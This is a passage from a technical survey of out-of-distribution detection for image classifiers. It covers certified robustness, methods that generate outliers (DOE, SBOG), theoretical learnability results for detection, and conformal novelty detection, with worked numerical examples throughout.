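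Adding more noise improves detection under attack but worsens it in ordinary use. With a base score called GEN, noise of standard deviation 0.025 gave an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% under the strongest score-raising attack. Noise of 0.1, the setting in the table, gave 84.7% and 54.3%. The stability bonus also helps less on harder problems. When CIFAR-100 supplied the known data, ranking inputs by stability alone gave an AUROC of 34%, so unknown inputs tended to have steadier scores than known ones. The full method did no better than the plain median in that case.

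These figures are measurements under particular attacks, not certificates. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack designed against ROSS itself. It was weaker than the standard attack, but a better one could still exist. A certificate would be hard to obtain at this noise level. When an input moves by a Euclidean distance $r$, its median score can rise no higher than the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantile of the original noisy scores. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 of them by 2/255 moves the input by 0.43, which is more than four standard deviations of the noise. The bound then depends on the top few scores in a million, and 25 noisy copies are too few to estimate it.

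### Beyond the certified region

A certificate near sampled outliers does not constrain the classifier anywhere else. If a network's confidence is certified to stay at or below 15% within eight levels of every surrogate, a second classifier could match it in those regions and label everything else "frog" with 99% confidence. The second classifier would have the same certificates but accept every X-ray outside the regions. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a classifier, but the proof does not rule it out.

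The certified regions are also tiny. DAL's main experiments draw surrogates from a collection of 80 million small images. Even if every image had a certificate for changes of up to eight levels at each pixel, the regions would together fill less than one part in $10^{3600}$ of the space of possible images of that size. This fraction exaggerates the problem because natural images occupy only a small part of that space, but a new photograph practically never matches an old one to within eight levels at every pixel.

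One can compute a certificate for any input when it arrives, including an X-ray. The ProoD paper reports that GOOD's certified ceilings generalise to kinds of outlier absent from training, even ones close to the known data. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from tests on particular outliers. Training does not ensure that the ceiling for the next X-ray will be 15% rather than 94%, and *Out-of-Distribution Data* notes that these methods depend heavily on the quality of their surrogate outliers.

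A guarantee for distant inputs requires a different basis. CCU, a method that the ProoD paper discusses, attaches simple density models of the known data and the outliers to the classifier, which ensures that confidence falls as an input moves away from the training data. This covers distant inputs, but not a fox that lies close to the known animals. A Lipschitz constant would also extend a certificate, since a loss of at most 0.1 within $\varepsilon$ of a surrogate implies a loss of at most $0.1+L(d-\varepsilon)$ at a distance $d$. With $L=0.5$ and an X-ray 100 units away, the limit is about 50, far above 1.76, the loss for a confident "frog" prediction. DAL's bound grows with distance in the same way once $P_{\text{new}}$ lies outside the ball.

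## The case for generating outliers beyond the surrogate data

A Wasserstein ball covers only distributions within its radius, and nobody knows in advance how far away the unknown inputs will be. Some researchers therefore drop the fixed ball but still train on bad cases. They use a generator to produce new outliers and train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them.

A generator and a ball are more closely related than they look. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, treat the inner maximisation of DRO as a way to construct a worst-case distribution. If the surrogate distribution has a density and the penalty is on squared Wasserstein distance, the search over distributions becomes a search over maps $T$ that send each outlier to a new place:

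$$\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{sur}}}\Big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;T(x))-\frac{1}{2\omega}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big]$$

A larger $\omega$ weakens the penalty on movement, as a smaller $\gamma$ does in DAL. Without the penalty, the map could send outliers anywhere, including onto photographs of cats, so a method that drops it needs to restrict the generator's output in some other way.

### Changing the weights instead of the images

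Distributional-agnostic Outlier Exposure (DOE), the predecessor of W-DOE, uses the classifier itself to generate outliers. Wang and colleagues, who proposed DOE in their paper on implicit outlier transformation, argue that training a separate generative model to imitate unseen data is generally intractable. They also argue that MixOE's blends of known and surrogate images cover little of the variety of inputs that may arrive. They object that VOS, which samples the low-probability edges of a Gaussian fitted to each class's features, assumes that the features are Gaussian and does little to improve the layers that compute them.

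DOE relies on a simple identity. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $z$ by a weight matrix $W$. Replace $W$ by $W(I+\alpha A)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ is another matrix and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the change. Then

$$W(I+\alpha A)\,z = W\big[(I+\alpha A)\,z\big],$$

so the layer's output is what the original weights would give for a transformed input, $(I+\alpha A)z$. For instance, take $\alpha=0.5$ and

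$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original layer turns $z$ into $(5,1)$. The changed weights are

$$W(I+\alpha A)=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1.5&-1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and they turn $z$ into $(9,1.5)$. The original weights give the same result for the input $(3.5,2)$. A search over $A$ is therefore a search over new inputs, though the computer never constructs them.

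The equality is exact for one layer. Theorem 1 of the DOE paper extends it to a whole network by carrying each layer's change back to the layer before, until it reaches the image. This step uses a first-order approximation. The theorem also requires every weight matrix to be square and invertible, which is rare in real networks, and every $A$ to have positive eigenvalues. Under these conditions, the transformed data follow a different distribution from the original data. According to a lemma, a network with one more layer can make the difference at least as large, and Wang and colleagues therefore expect deep networks to produce strong transformations.

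To prove that the distributions differ, they compute $\log|I+\alpha A|$, the logarithm of a determinant, and interpret it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example the determinant is 3, which gives 1.10. This quantity is actually the increase in entropy, a measure of how spread out the data are. It compares the original density at each point with the new density where that point lands, whereas the divergence compares both densities at the same point. The conclusion still holds, because identical distributions have equal entropy, but the number does not measure how different the distributions are. For example, doubling every value drawn from a one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives $\log2=0.69$ whatever the Gaussian's mean, but the true divergence is 0.32 if the mean is zero and 12.8 if it is 10.

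In practice, DOE adds a perturbation $\alpha P$ to the weights. This is equivalent to the multiplication above when $P=WA$, but such an $A$ does not always exist. For example, if a layer maps a single number $z$ to the pair $(z,0)$, perturbing its second weight can change the output to $(z,\alpha z)$. No input to the original layer gives that pair, so no transformation of the data has the same effect as the perturbation.

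### Searching for the worst regret

DOE also introduced the regret objective that W-DOE later combined with a Wasserstein ball. DOE takes the worst case over all distributions of unknown inputs, without limiting them to a radius. Wang and colleagues prefer regret to plain risk because the space of possible outliers is so large that a model may be unable to fit some of them. Regret subtracts the loss that no model could avoid, so training does not focus on a distribution on which every model does poorly.

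This reason is weaker than it sounds, because the unavoidable part is zero, as it is in W-DOE. The definition of regret doesn't require the comparison model to classify the known animals as well. Regret would be more useful if it did. It would then be low on any cat photographs mixed in with the outliers, because no accurate classifier can be unsure about them.

Since nobody can search all distributions of unknown inputs, DOE searches over perturbations of limited size and applies them to the surrogates. Writing $R_{\text{in}}(W)$ and $R_{\text{sur}}(W)$ for the losses of a network with weights $W$, the objective is

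$$\min_W\;R_{\text{in}}(W)+\lambda\max_{\|P\|\le1}\Big[R_{\text{sur}}(W+\alpha P)-\min_{W'}R_{\text{sur}}(W'+\alpha P)\Big].$$

Computing the inner minimum exactly would mean training a new network for every candidate $P$. DOE instead multiplies all the class scores by a common factor $\sigma$ and measures how fast the loss changes at $\sigma=1$:

$$G(P)=\left(\frac{d}{d\sigma}R_{\text{sur}}\big(\sigma f_{W+\alpha P}\big)\Big|_{\sigma=1}\right)^2$$

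A large value means that simply rescaling the scores would change the loss a lot, so the model is probably far from its best. For a single outlier, the derivative is the probability-weighted average of the class scores minus their plain average, which is zero for a flat prediction. With ten classes, nine of them equally probable, the estimate behaves as follows:

| Probability of the top class | Loss above its minimum | Derivative | Estimated regret |
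|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 3.52 | 12.4 |

The estimate rises with the loss, but not in proportion to it. Exact regret and loss are equal here, so the estimate presumably explains why Wang and colleagues measured a lower FPR95 with regret than with risk.

Training begins with a few epochs of ordinary outlier exposure. After that, each step draws a batch of known images and a batch of surrogates. Starting from $P=0$, DOE takes one gradient step that increases $G$ and rescales the result to the allowed size. The worst perturbation for one batch may differ from the worst for the whole surrogate set, so DOE keeps a moving average:

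$$P_{\text{avg}}\leftarrow(1-\beta)P_{\text{avg}}+\beta P$$

With $\beta=0.6$, the current batch contributes 60% of the average, the previous one 24% and the one before that 9.6%. DOE then updates $W$ to reduce the classification loss under the ordinary weights and the outlier loss under $W+\alpha P_{\text{avg}}$. The strength $\alpha$ varies randomly between 0.0001 and 0.1 at each step to cover a wider range of outliers. The finished detector uses $W$ without perturbation.

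That update differs somewhat from training on transformed outliers. In the matrix example, let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Training on the transformed input would change $W$ in proportion to $\delta\,(3.5,2)$. DOE holds the perturbation fixed while it updates $W$, so it changes the weights in proportion to $\delta\,(2,1)$, where $(2,1)$ is the original input. The transformation therefore affects the update only through $\delta$, which is computed from the layer's output for the transformed outlier.

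### Whether the transformed outliers are the right ones

Theorem 1 shows that the distribution changes, but not in which direction. Suppose that in some feature space the surrogates are centred at $(2,1)$, photographs of cats at $(4,2)$ and X-rays at $(0,5)$. Setting $A=I$ and $\alpha=1$ meets the theorem's condition on $A$ and doubles every feature. The surrogates' centre moves to $(4,2)$, the same point as the cats' centre, and its distance from the X-rays' centre grows from 4.5 to 5.0 units. DOE's own perturbations are much weaker than this, but the theorem doesn't rule out that they move the surrogates in the same direction.

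The second problem is that DOE assumes the transformed surrogates are still valid outliers. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption on the ground that their objective contains no term pulling the new data towards known data in content or style, but it also contains no term keeping them apart. The search also favours outliers that the classifier labels confidently, and the inputs that a good classifier labels most confidently are real animals. If a transformed surrogate resembles a cat, the outlier loss lowers the classifier's confidence in cats and causes false alarms. The classification loss counteracts this, and a small $\alpha$ limits the damage. When Wang and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1, the detector did far worse than at any smaller fixed value they tried. Either invalid outliers or unstable training would explain that result.

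The case for closing the gap between surrogates and unknown inputs depends on two assumptions. The first is that the true distribution of unknown inputs contains everything outside the known classes, so any valid new outlier is worth learning from. The second is that the transformations are flexible enough to cover many of the cases that will arise at test time. If both hold, more varied outliers should help. But a detector has limited capacity, and outliers that resemble nothing in the test domain may use it up.

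The DOE paper also proves a bound for the trained model, but on the method's own objective. With enough known and surrogate examples, the trained model's classification loss and worst regret over the allowed perturbations together come close to the best attainable. The bound does not involve $P_{\text{new}}$, the distribution of unknown inputs, so it stays the same wherever the X-rays are, whereas DAL's bound at least reflects the difficulty by getting worse as the X-rays move away from the surrogates. Wang and colleagues also point out that DOE's bound is loose when the surrogate sample is small, so generating outliers does not remove the need to collect them.

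### Sinkhorn distance and weakly supported points

Sun and Liu avoid collecting surrogate data. Their method, Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation (SBOG), searches for points at the edge of the known data and generates images from them. They argue that low density alone is a poor guide. A point in feature space may be far from the training examples because it is near an informative boundary, or because it lies in a region from which no generator can make a sensible image.

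They take their measure of support from Sinkhorn DRO, which replaces the Wasserstein distance by a smoothed version:

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,c(z,z')+\varepsilon\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes\nu)\Big\}$$

The first term is the usual cost of transport. The second penalises transport plans that differ from drawing independently from $P$ and a reference distribution $\nu$. (Sun and Liu also add a constant that makes the minimum value zero.) The penalty is infinite if $Q$ places probability where $\nu$ has none. The worst-case distribution must therefore be absolutely continuous with respect to $\nu$, which the user chooses (*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2021).

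The choice of $\nu$ determines where the worst-case distribution can place probability. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) shows that if $\nu$ is a Gaussian over the whole space, the worst-case distribution also covers the whole space, while the Wasserstein worst case in the same example sits on two points. An X-ray would then receive some probability, but it would receive none if $\nu$ covered only photographs of animals, however large the radius.

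SBOG uses the features $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of the known images as its reference. For a candidate point $z$, it computes the support and the energy

$$K_\varepsilon(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon},\qquad E(z)=-\varepsilon\log K_\varepsilon(z),$$

where $d$ is a distance between features. The energy is the lowest cost of supporting $z$ from known examples, as an equivalent formula makes clear:

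$$E(z)=\min_{w}\Big\{\sum_i w_i\,d(z,z_i)+\varepsilon\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)\Big\}$$

The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The first sum is the average distance to the supporting examples, and the second is a penalty for relying on only a few of them. Suppose there are four cats and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. A point at distance 0.1 from all four has an energy of 0.10. A point at distance 0.1 from one cat and 0.5 from the others has an energy of 0.17, because relying on one example in four adds $0.05\log4=0.07$. A point at distance 0.5 from all four has an energy of 0.50.

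Sun and Liu acknowledge that with squared Euclidean distance the energy ranks points exactly as a Gaussian kernel density estimate would, though they say the two differ in other settings. But for features of unit length, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the equivalence also holds in the normalised cosine space they use for images. If SBOG picks better anchors than a kernel density estimate, as they report, the reason is presumably another choice, such as the kernel width or the set of neighbours over which they compute the energy.

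### From weak support to pictures

To generate outliers, SBOG first picks the known features with the highest energy as anchors. For cats, these might come from hairless cats or cats photographed from below. SBOG then adds Gaussian noise to an anchor to produce many candidates. It discards those whose energy is below a threshold, or whose features point too far away from an embedding of the class name, such as "cat". It passes the remaining candidate with the highest energy to a decoder. For images, the decoder is Stable Diffusion, conditioned on the anchor's class.

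The semantic constraint requires each candidate to stay close to the class name, which keeps a candidate that started from a cat from drifting in among the dogs. With the constraint in place, 82% of candidates had their nearest known example in the intended class. When Sun and Liu removed it, the share fell to 38%.

High agreement with the class can also hurt a detector, though. A picture that comes from the features of an unusual cat, stays close to the word "cat" and passes through a generator conditioned on "cat" may well show a cat. The classifier should then label it "cat", and training it to be unsure makes false alarms on hairless cats more likely. The energy threshold does not rule this out. For images, it is the 95th percentile of the energies of known features in each class, so one real photograph in twenty already exceeds it. Like DOE, SBOG assumes that the outliers it generates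 are valid, but in SBOG the doubtful cases are concentrated among rare members of the known classes.

The search also stays near its anchors. In the image experiments, the features have 768 coordinates and unit length, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.012 in each coordinate. The noise vector is therefore about 0.33 long and nearly perpendicular to the anchor, which puts almost every candidate about 18 degrees away. If an X-ray's features lie 80 degrees from those of every animal, the search will not reach them.

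Sun and Liu prove that, with enough known examples, the accept-or-reject decisions for a fixed pool of candidates match those based on the true distribution. The number of examples their bound requires grows as $1/K_\varepsilon^2$ for the least supported candidate, so the guarantee is weakest far from the known data. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the same margin from the threshold, raising that candidate's energy from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies the requirement by about 3,000. They also prove that the outputs approach those of a sampler that uses the true energy, but state that this result implies nothing about an independently defined boundary.

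They tested that separately on artificial time series for which they could calculate the correct boundary. SBOG put 63% of its points in the boundary band, about twice the share for rival generators. It covered an average of 24% of each boundary region, but only 1% of the worst-covered one.

### What DRO contributes to the Sinkhorn method

SBOG does not solve a DRO problem for any particular task, but Sun and Liu justify its selection rule by the dual form of Sinkhorn DRO. For a loss $f$ and a multiplier $\gamma$, it contains

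$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\gamma\varepsilon\log\int e^{f(u)/(\gamma\varepsilon)-d(z,u)/\varepsilon}\,d\nu(u)+\gamma E(z)\Big],$$

where the last term is SBOG's energy.

The connection is real but limited. The average is over points $z$ from the centre of the uncertainty set, so the energy of a newly generated candidate never enters the formula. If the loss is zero everywhere, the two terms cancel, so high energy alone does not make a point bad for any model. For the energy in the dual to match the one in the algorithm, $\nu$ must also consist of the known features. Every distribution in the Sinkhorn ball is then a reweighting of those features, which is the same support limit that f-divergence balls have. SBOG goes beyond the known examples only by adding Gaussian noise, which is not part of the DRO problem.

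An optional version does use Sinkhorn DRO in training, to shape the features before the search. It replaces an image's similarity to each class name with the lowest average similarity over a Sinkhorn ball around the image. This makes the features more stable near each image. It isn't a worst case for classification, though, because an adversary would lower the similarity to the correct class and raise it for the others.

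### Starting from surrogates or from known data

The two generators have nearly opposite strengths:

| | DOE | SBOG |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Surrogate outliers | Known examples with weak support |
| Source of new outliers | A change of weights that raises estimated regret | Random noise around each anchor |
| Preference | Outliers that the classifier labels confidently | Outliers with little support from known data |
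| Safeguard against invalid outliers | None beyond the small size of the change | Energy threshold and semantic constraint |
| Main limit on the search | The surrogates and the shared transformation | The noise level, the features and the decoder |

DOE responds to the classifier's current mistakes. If the model confidently labels distorted street scenes as horses, the search can find that distortion and training can correct the error. The search can also start far from the animal images, because the surrogates may include textures, street scenes or medical images. But the same weight change applies to every outlier in a batch, and if the surrogates contain nothing like an X-ray, the transformed surrogates will come near one only by chance.

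SBOG does not use the classifier's errors to generate outliers, so it may generate them in regions where the detector already works. Its advantage is with unknown inputs that resemble known ones. For example, an image of a fox may fall just outside the region of dog images, where SBOG places many of its outliers and a surrogate dataset of textures has none.

A layer of outliers around the animals doesn't necessarily protect an ordinary network against inputs further out. Suppose there are two classes and the last layer multiplies the features by its weights without adding a constant. If an outlier at the edge of the known data has scores of 0.2 and 0, the top class gets a harmless probability of 55%. An input ten times as far out in the same direction has scores of 2 and 0, so the top class gets 88%.

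## The case that no detector can be guaranteed against every unknown distribution

Every method so far covers some unknown inputs and leaves others out. One might hope to close the gap by putting every possible distribution into the uncertainty set, but a short calculation rules this out. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that a detector accepts, so that its miss rate on an unknown distribution $Q$ is $Q(A)$. If $A$ contains even one input $x_0$, the uncertainty set includes the point mass $\delta_{x_0}$, which is the distribution that produces $x_0$ every time. Therefore

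$$\sup_Q\,Q(A)\;\ge\;\delta_{x_0}(A)=1.$$

A deterministic detector has a worst-case miss rate of 100% unless it rejects every input, in which case the rate is 0%. Accepting inputs at random doesn't help much. If the detector accepts $x$ with probability $a(x)$, its worst-case miss rate is the largest value of $a$, which is at least the average of $a$ over the known data. A detector that accepts 95% of animal photographs therefore has a worst-case miss rate of at least 95%.

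A useful guarantee must exclude some distributions, starting with those that produce known inputs, since accepting a known input is not a miss. Even then, the worst-case miss rate is 100% if the detector accepts a single input from outside the known classes. Stronger exclusions lower this rate. For example, if the unknown distribution must be a reweighting of the surrogate outliers in which no weight more than doubles, a detector that accepts 3% of the surrogates misses at most 6% of the unknown inputs. Similarly, DAL's bound is informative only for unknown distributions inside or close to its Wasserstein ball.

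### What it means to learn detection

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, study which exclusions are enough. A *domain* in their theory is a known distribution mixed with an unknown one, and a *domain space* is the set of domains that might arise. The learner receives $n$ labelled known examples and chooses a hypothesis $h$ from a set $\mathcal H$, such as all the detectors that a certain network can represent. It never sees an unknown input. If a share $\pi$ of test inputs is unknown, the risk is

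$$R_\pi(h)=(1-\pi)\,E_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\,E_{\text{new}}(h),$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average loss on known inputs, from false alarms and wrong labels, and $E_{\text{new}}$ is the average loss on unknown inputs, from misses.

Detection is *learnable* in a domain space if there are an algorithm $\mathcal A$ and a sequence $\epsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero such that, for every domain in the space,

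$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P_{\text{in}}^n}\Big[R_\pi(\mathcal A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_\pi(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n).$$

This standard is more lenient than the one in the opening calculation. It compares the learner with the best hypothesis for the same domain, so a learner is not penalized for failing to separate foxes from dogs if they look identical. But $\epsilon(n)$ has to be the same for every domain. Since nobody knows $\pi$ in advance, Fang and colleagues focus on spaces in which each pair of distributions occurs with every value of $\pi$ in $[0, 1)$.

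In such a space, learning requires what they call the linear condition:

$$\inf_{h}R_\pi(h)=(1-\pi)\inf_{h}E_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\inf_{h}E_{\text{new}}(h)$$

On the left, one hypothesis has to handle both kinds of input. On the right, each kind has its own best hypothesis.

The condition is necessary because the training sample contains only known data, so the learner's choice of hypothesis cannot depend on $\pi$. The same hypothesis must be nearly optimal both when $\pi$ is zero, which requires almost the lowest possible loss on known inputs, and when $\pi$ is close to one, which requires almost the lowest possible loss on unknown inputs. Because a single hypothesis comes close to both minima, the two sides of the condition are equal. Fang and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient for a space with only one pair of distributions.

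### Overlapping and separate supports

The linear condition fails easily when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose 10% of the known photographs are dark silhouettes of dogs, 30% of the unknown inputs are silhouettes of foxes that look exactly the same, and everything else is easy to classify. Rejecting silhouettes gives a risk of $0.1(1-\pi)$ and accepting them gives a risk of $0.3\pi$, so rejection is better only if unknown inputs make up more than a quarter of all inputs, a share the learner doesn't know. The linear condition requires the lowest combined risk to be zero, because one hypothesis makes no errors on known inputs and another rejects every unknown input. But at $\pi=0.5$ the lowest attainable risk is 5%.

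A domain space that contains every possible domain includes cases like this one. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in that space for any hypothesis set with at least two different patterns of acceptance and rejection.

AUROC does not depend on $\pi$, but switching to it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose half the known images are dogs and half are cats. If an unknown distribution looks exactly like the dogs, the best ranking puts cats above dogs and gets an AUROC of 75%. If another looks exactly like the cats, the reverse ranking gets 75%, but no ranking gets 75% on both. An equal mixture of the two unknown distributions is identical to the known data, so every ranking gets 50% on it. Learning under AUROC would require the best result on the mixture to equal the average of the two best results, which is 75%.

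If the known and unknown distributions have separate supports, no input can come from both, but a limited hypothesis set can still leave no single detector that is best for every $\pi$. Suppose each input is a number and every available detector accepts all numbers up to some threshold. Half the known inputs are at 1, half are at 3, and the unknown inputs are at 2. A threshold of 1 rejects half the known inputs, and a threshold of 3 accepts all the unknown ones. Which threshold is better again depends on $\pi$, and here the cutoff is one third.

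Fang and colleagues generalise this using the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can accept and reject in every combination. They prove that, even with separate supports, detection is not learnable if the VC dimension is finite, each input is rejected by at least one hypothesis, and there is no limit on how many inputs a hypothesis can accept. Ordinary classification is learnable when the VC dimension is finite, so detection is strictly harder. Fang and colleagues also prove a similar theorem for AUROC.

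### Conditions that make detection learnable

Detection can be learned with separate supports if the set of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues show that, with one known class and a hypothesis set that includes accepting everything, detection is learnable exactly when the hypothesis set contains every pattern of acceptance and rejection, except perhaps rejecting everything. The learner can then accept only the inputs it has seen, which produces no misses, and its false alarms disappear as the sample grows. The theorem offers little practical reassurance, even though digital images are finite in number. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the number of examples this learner needs grows with the number of known images it might meet.

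Another approach is to limit the number of possible known distributions, since designers usually work with only a few datasets. If the inputs also lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when the domain space meets a compatibility condition. This condition requires that, for each known distribution and any small tolerance, some hypothesis is within that tolerance of optimal on both the known data and every unknown distribution that may accompany it. For the animal classifier, a single detector might handle both X-rays and textures. Adding foxes that look like dogs could break the condition, because rejecting them would also mean rejecting dogs.

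Fang and colleagues also study domains in which an equal mixture of known and unknown data has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ relative to a fixed measure $\mu$. When $\mu$ is an ordinary volume, the upper limit rules out the point masses in the opening calculation. If a detector wrongly accepts a region of measure 0.01 and $b$ is 5, the region can hold at most $2\times5\times0.01=10\%$ of the unknown inputs. The lower limit is a demanding assumption because known and unknown data together must cover the whole support of $\mu$, with no part left nearly empty.

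Their overall conclusion is that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms.

### Letting the sample size depend on the known data

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turn some of these negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition. They distinguish two kinds of learnability. In *uniform* learning, the number of examples may depend only on the target error and the permitted probability of failure, so one number has to suffice for every domain in the space. In *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm may keep drawing examples until it is satisfied, provided that it eventually stops. The number then also depends on the known distribution, but not on the unknown one, which the learner never sees. They ignore class labels, since their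 question is only whether to accept or reject, and they allow any detector at all:

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Impossible | Impossible |
| Supports more than $\tau$ apart | Possible | Possible if the known support has a diameter below $R$ |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth density for the known or the unknown data | Possible | Possible if the known support has a diameter below $R$ |
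| Disjoint supports and a convex known support | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with a density for the known data | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a bounded diameter |

The learner has to know the constants beforehand, including the gap $\tau$, the diameter $R$ and the degree of smoothness.

To see why disjoint supports are not enough, suppose the known data are a huge collection of photographs, all equally likely, and the unknown distribution always produces one further photograph of the same general kind. A learner that has seen only a tiny part of the collection cannot tell the extra photograph from the known ones it hasn't seen yet. If it accepts new photographs with probability $a$, its risk, averaged over the choice of extra photograph, is about

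$$(1-\pi)(1-a)+\pi a,$$

which is never below the smaller of $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. With $\pi=0.2$ the risk is at least 20%, the same as for accepting everything. A learner that may ask for more examples still has to stop at some point, and a larger collection will defeat it. Garov and Chaudhuri state a slightly weaker limit, namely that no learning rule can keep its expected risk below $\pi(1-\pi)$ on all such domains, which is 16% here.

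Learning can fail even when the hypothesis set contains a perfect detector for every domain. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that out-of-distribution detection is learnable whenever the VC dimension is finite and some hypothesis has zero risk on each domain. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this with a set of detectors that each accept every point in the interval from 0 to 1 except one. The set has VC dimension one and includes a perfect detector for every domain, but a learner cannot tell from any finite sample which point is missing.

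If every unknown input is more than $\tau$ from the known support, however, a detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example without missing any unknown input. Its false alarm rate falls as the balls around the training examples cover more of the known data. A non-uniform learner can estimate this rate on fresh known examples and stop when it accepts nearly all of them. These examples provide evidence only about false alarms, so the protection against misses depends entirely on the assumed gap.

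The number of examples needed can still be enormous. Suppose the known data have two features and fit in a square ten units wide, with a gap of one unit. About 200 cells, each less than one unit across, cover the square, and 1,500 examples are enough to keep the expected false alarm rate below 5%. With ten features, the same calculation gives $10^{15}$ cells. Real data may fill only a small part of that space, which would greatly reduce that number.

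Smoothness also allows unknown inputs close to the known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits how abruptly a density $f$ can change:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le C\,\|x-x'\|^{\gamma}$$

If the unknown data have such a density, it is zero at every known example and at most $Cr^\gamma$ within distance $r$ of one, so sufficiently small balls around the known examples contain few unknown inputs. If the known data have such a density instead, it must be low near the unknown support, so the learner can accept inputs in regions where it estimates the density to be high.

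Convexity is not enough to guarantee a useful detector, even though it lets the detector safely accept every point between known examples. If 99% of the known data lie on a circle and the other 1% inside it, the region between any finite set of examples contains almost none of the circle, so the detector rejects about 99% of known inputs however many examples it has seen. Requiring the known data to have a density rules this case out.

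### Learners that also see surrogate outliers

Both theories define a learner that trains only on known data, and Garov and Chaudhuri explicitly set outlier exposure aside, so the positive results don't show whether surrogates help. The negative results do cover some learners that use surrogates, because Fang and colleagues count any rule that turns known examples into a hypothesis as an algorithm, including one with a fixed collection of textures built in. The impossibility theorems still apply to such a rule if the unknown distribution can be anything in the domain space, whatever the textures look like.

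The theorems still apply to a detector trained on surrogate outliers unless the surrogates carry information about the unknown inputs. In the DAL paper, Wang and colleagues present outlier exposure as a way to relax the strong conditions that Fang and colleagues need, but they note that surrogates can differ arbitrarily from real unknown inputs.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) gives a bound that covers training with surrogates. The detection error is at most the sum of the training error, a term for the model's complexity, an error that optimisation can reduce, and a term for distribution shift. The shift term is the largest disagreement at test time between the ideal detector and any detector that is ideal for the surrogates. Suppose the surrogates are textures, and one detector rejects both textures and X-rays while another rejects textures but accepts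 X-rays. Both are perfect on the surrogates, but they disagree on X-rays, so the shift term is large if X-rays are common at test time. Nobody can calculate this term without a sample of the real unknown inputs.

### Limiting false alarms without modelling the unknown

Conformal methods avoid the impossibility results by promising less. They compare the score of a new input with the scores of $n$ known examples that played no part in training. With a score $s$ that is high for familiar inputs, the conformal p-value is

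$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If an X-ray scores below all but two of 99 held-out animal photographs, its p-value is $3/100=0.03$, so a detector that rejects inputs with p-values up to 0.05 rejects it.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new input is equally likely. A new photograph of a cat is then as likely as any of the others to have the lowest score of the 100, so its p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Unlike the moment-based threshold of the minimax probability machine, this threshold does not need a wide margin to allow for strangely shaped distributions. The score can come from any detector, including one trained by DRO.

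Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, extend this to many test inputs. The p-values depend on each other because they all use the same held-out examples. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) explains that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is still valid because this dependence is positive. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of known inputs among those rejected. For a limit of 10%, it sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th is at most $0.1k/m$, and rejects the first $k$ inputs. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.75, the thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so it rejects the first two inputs.

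The 5% limit is an average over possible sets of held-out examples, and an unlucky set can give a higher false alarm rate. Bates and colleagues therefore also provide p-values that are valid for the particular set used, and a bound on the false alarm rate that holds at all thresholds at once. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) uses the full dataset, so it needs less known data. It also extends false discovery control to test data from a shifted version of the reference distribution.

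None of these methods limits the miss rate. If the classifier labels an X-ray "frog" with more confidence than it has for most real frogs, the p-value is high and the detector accepts the image as in-distribution. Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't prevent such misses, because a detector that never rejects anything has a false discovery rate of zero.

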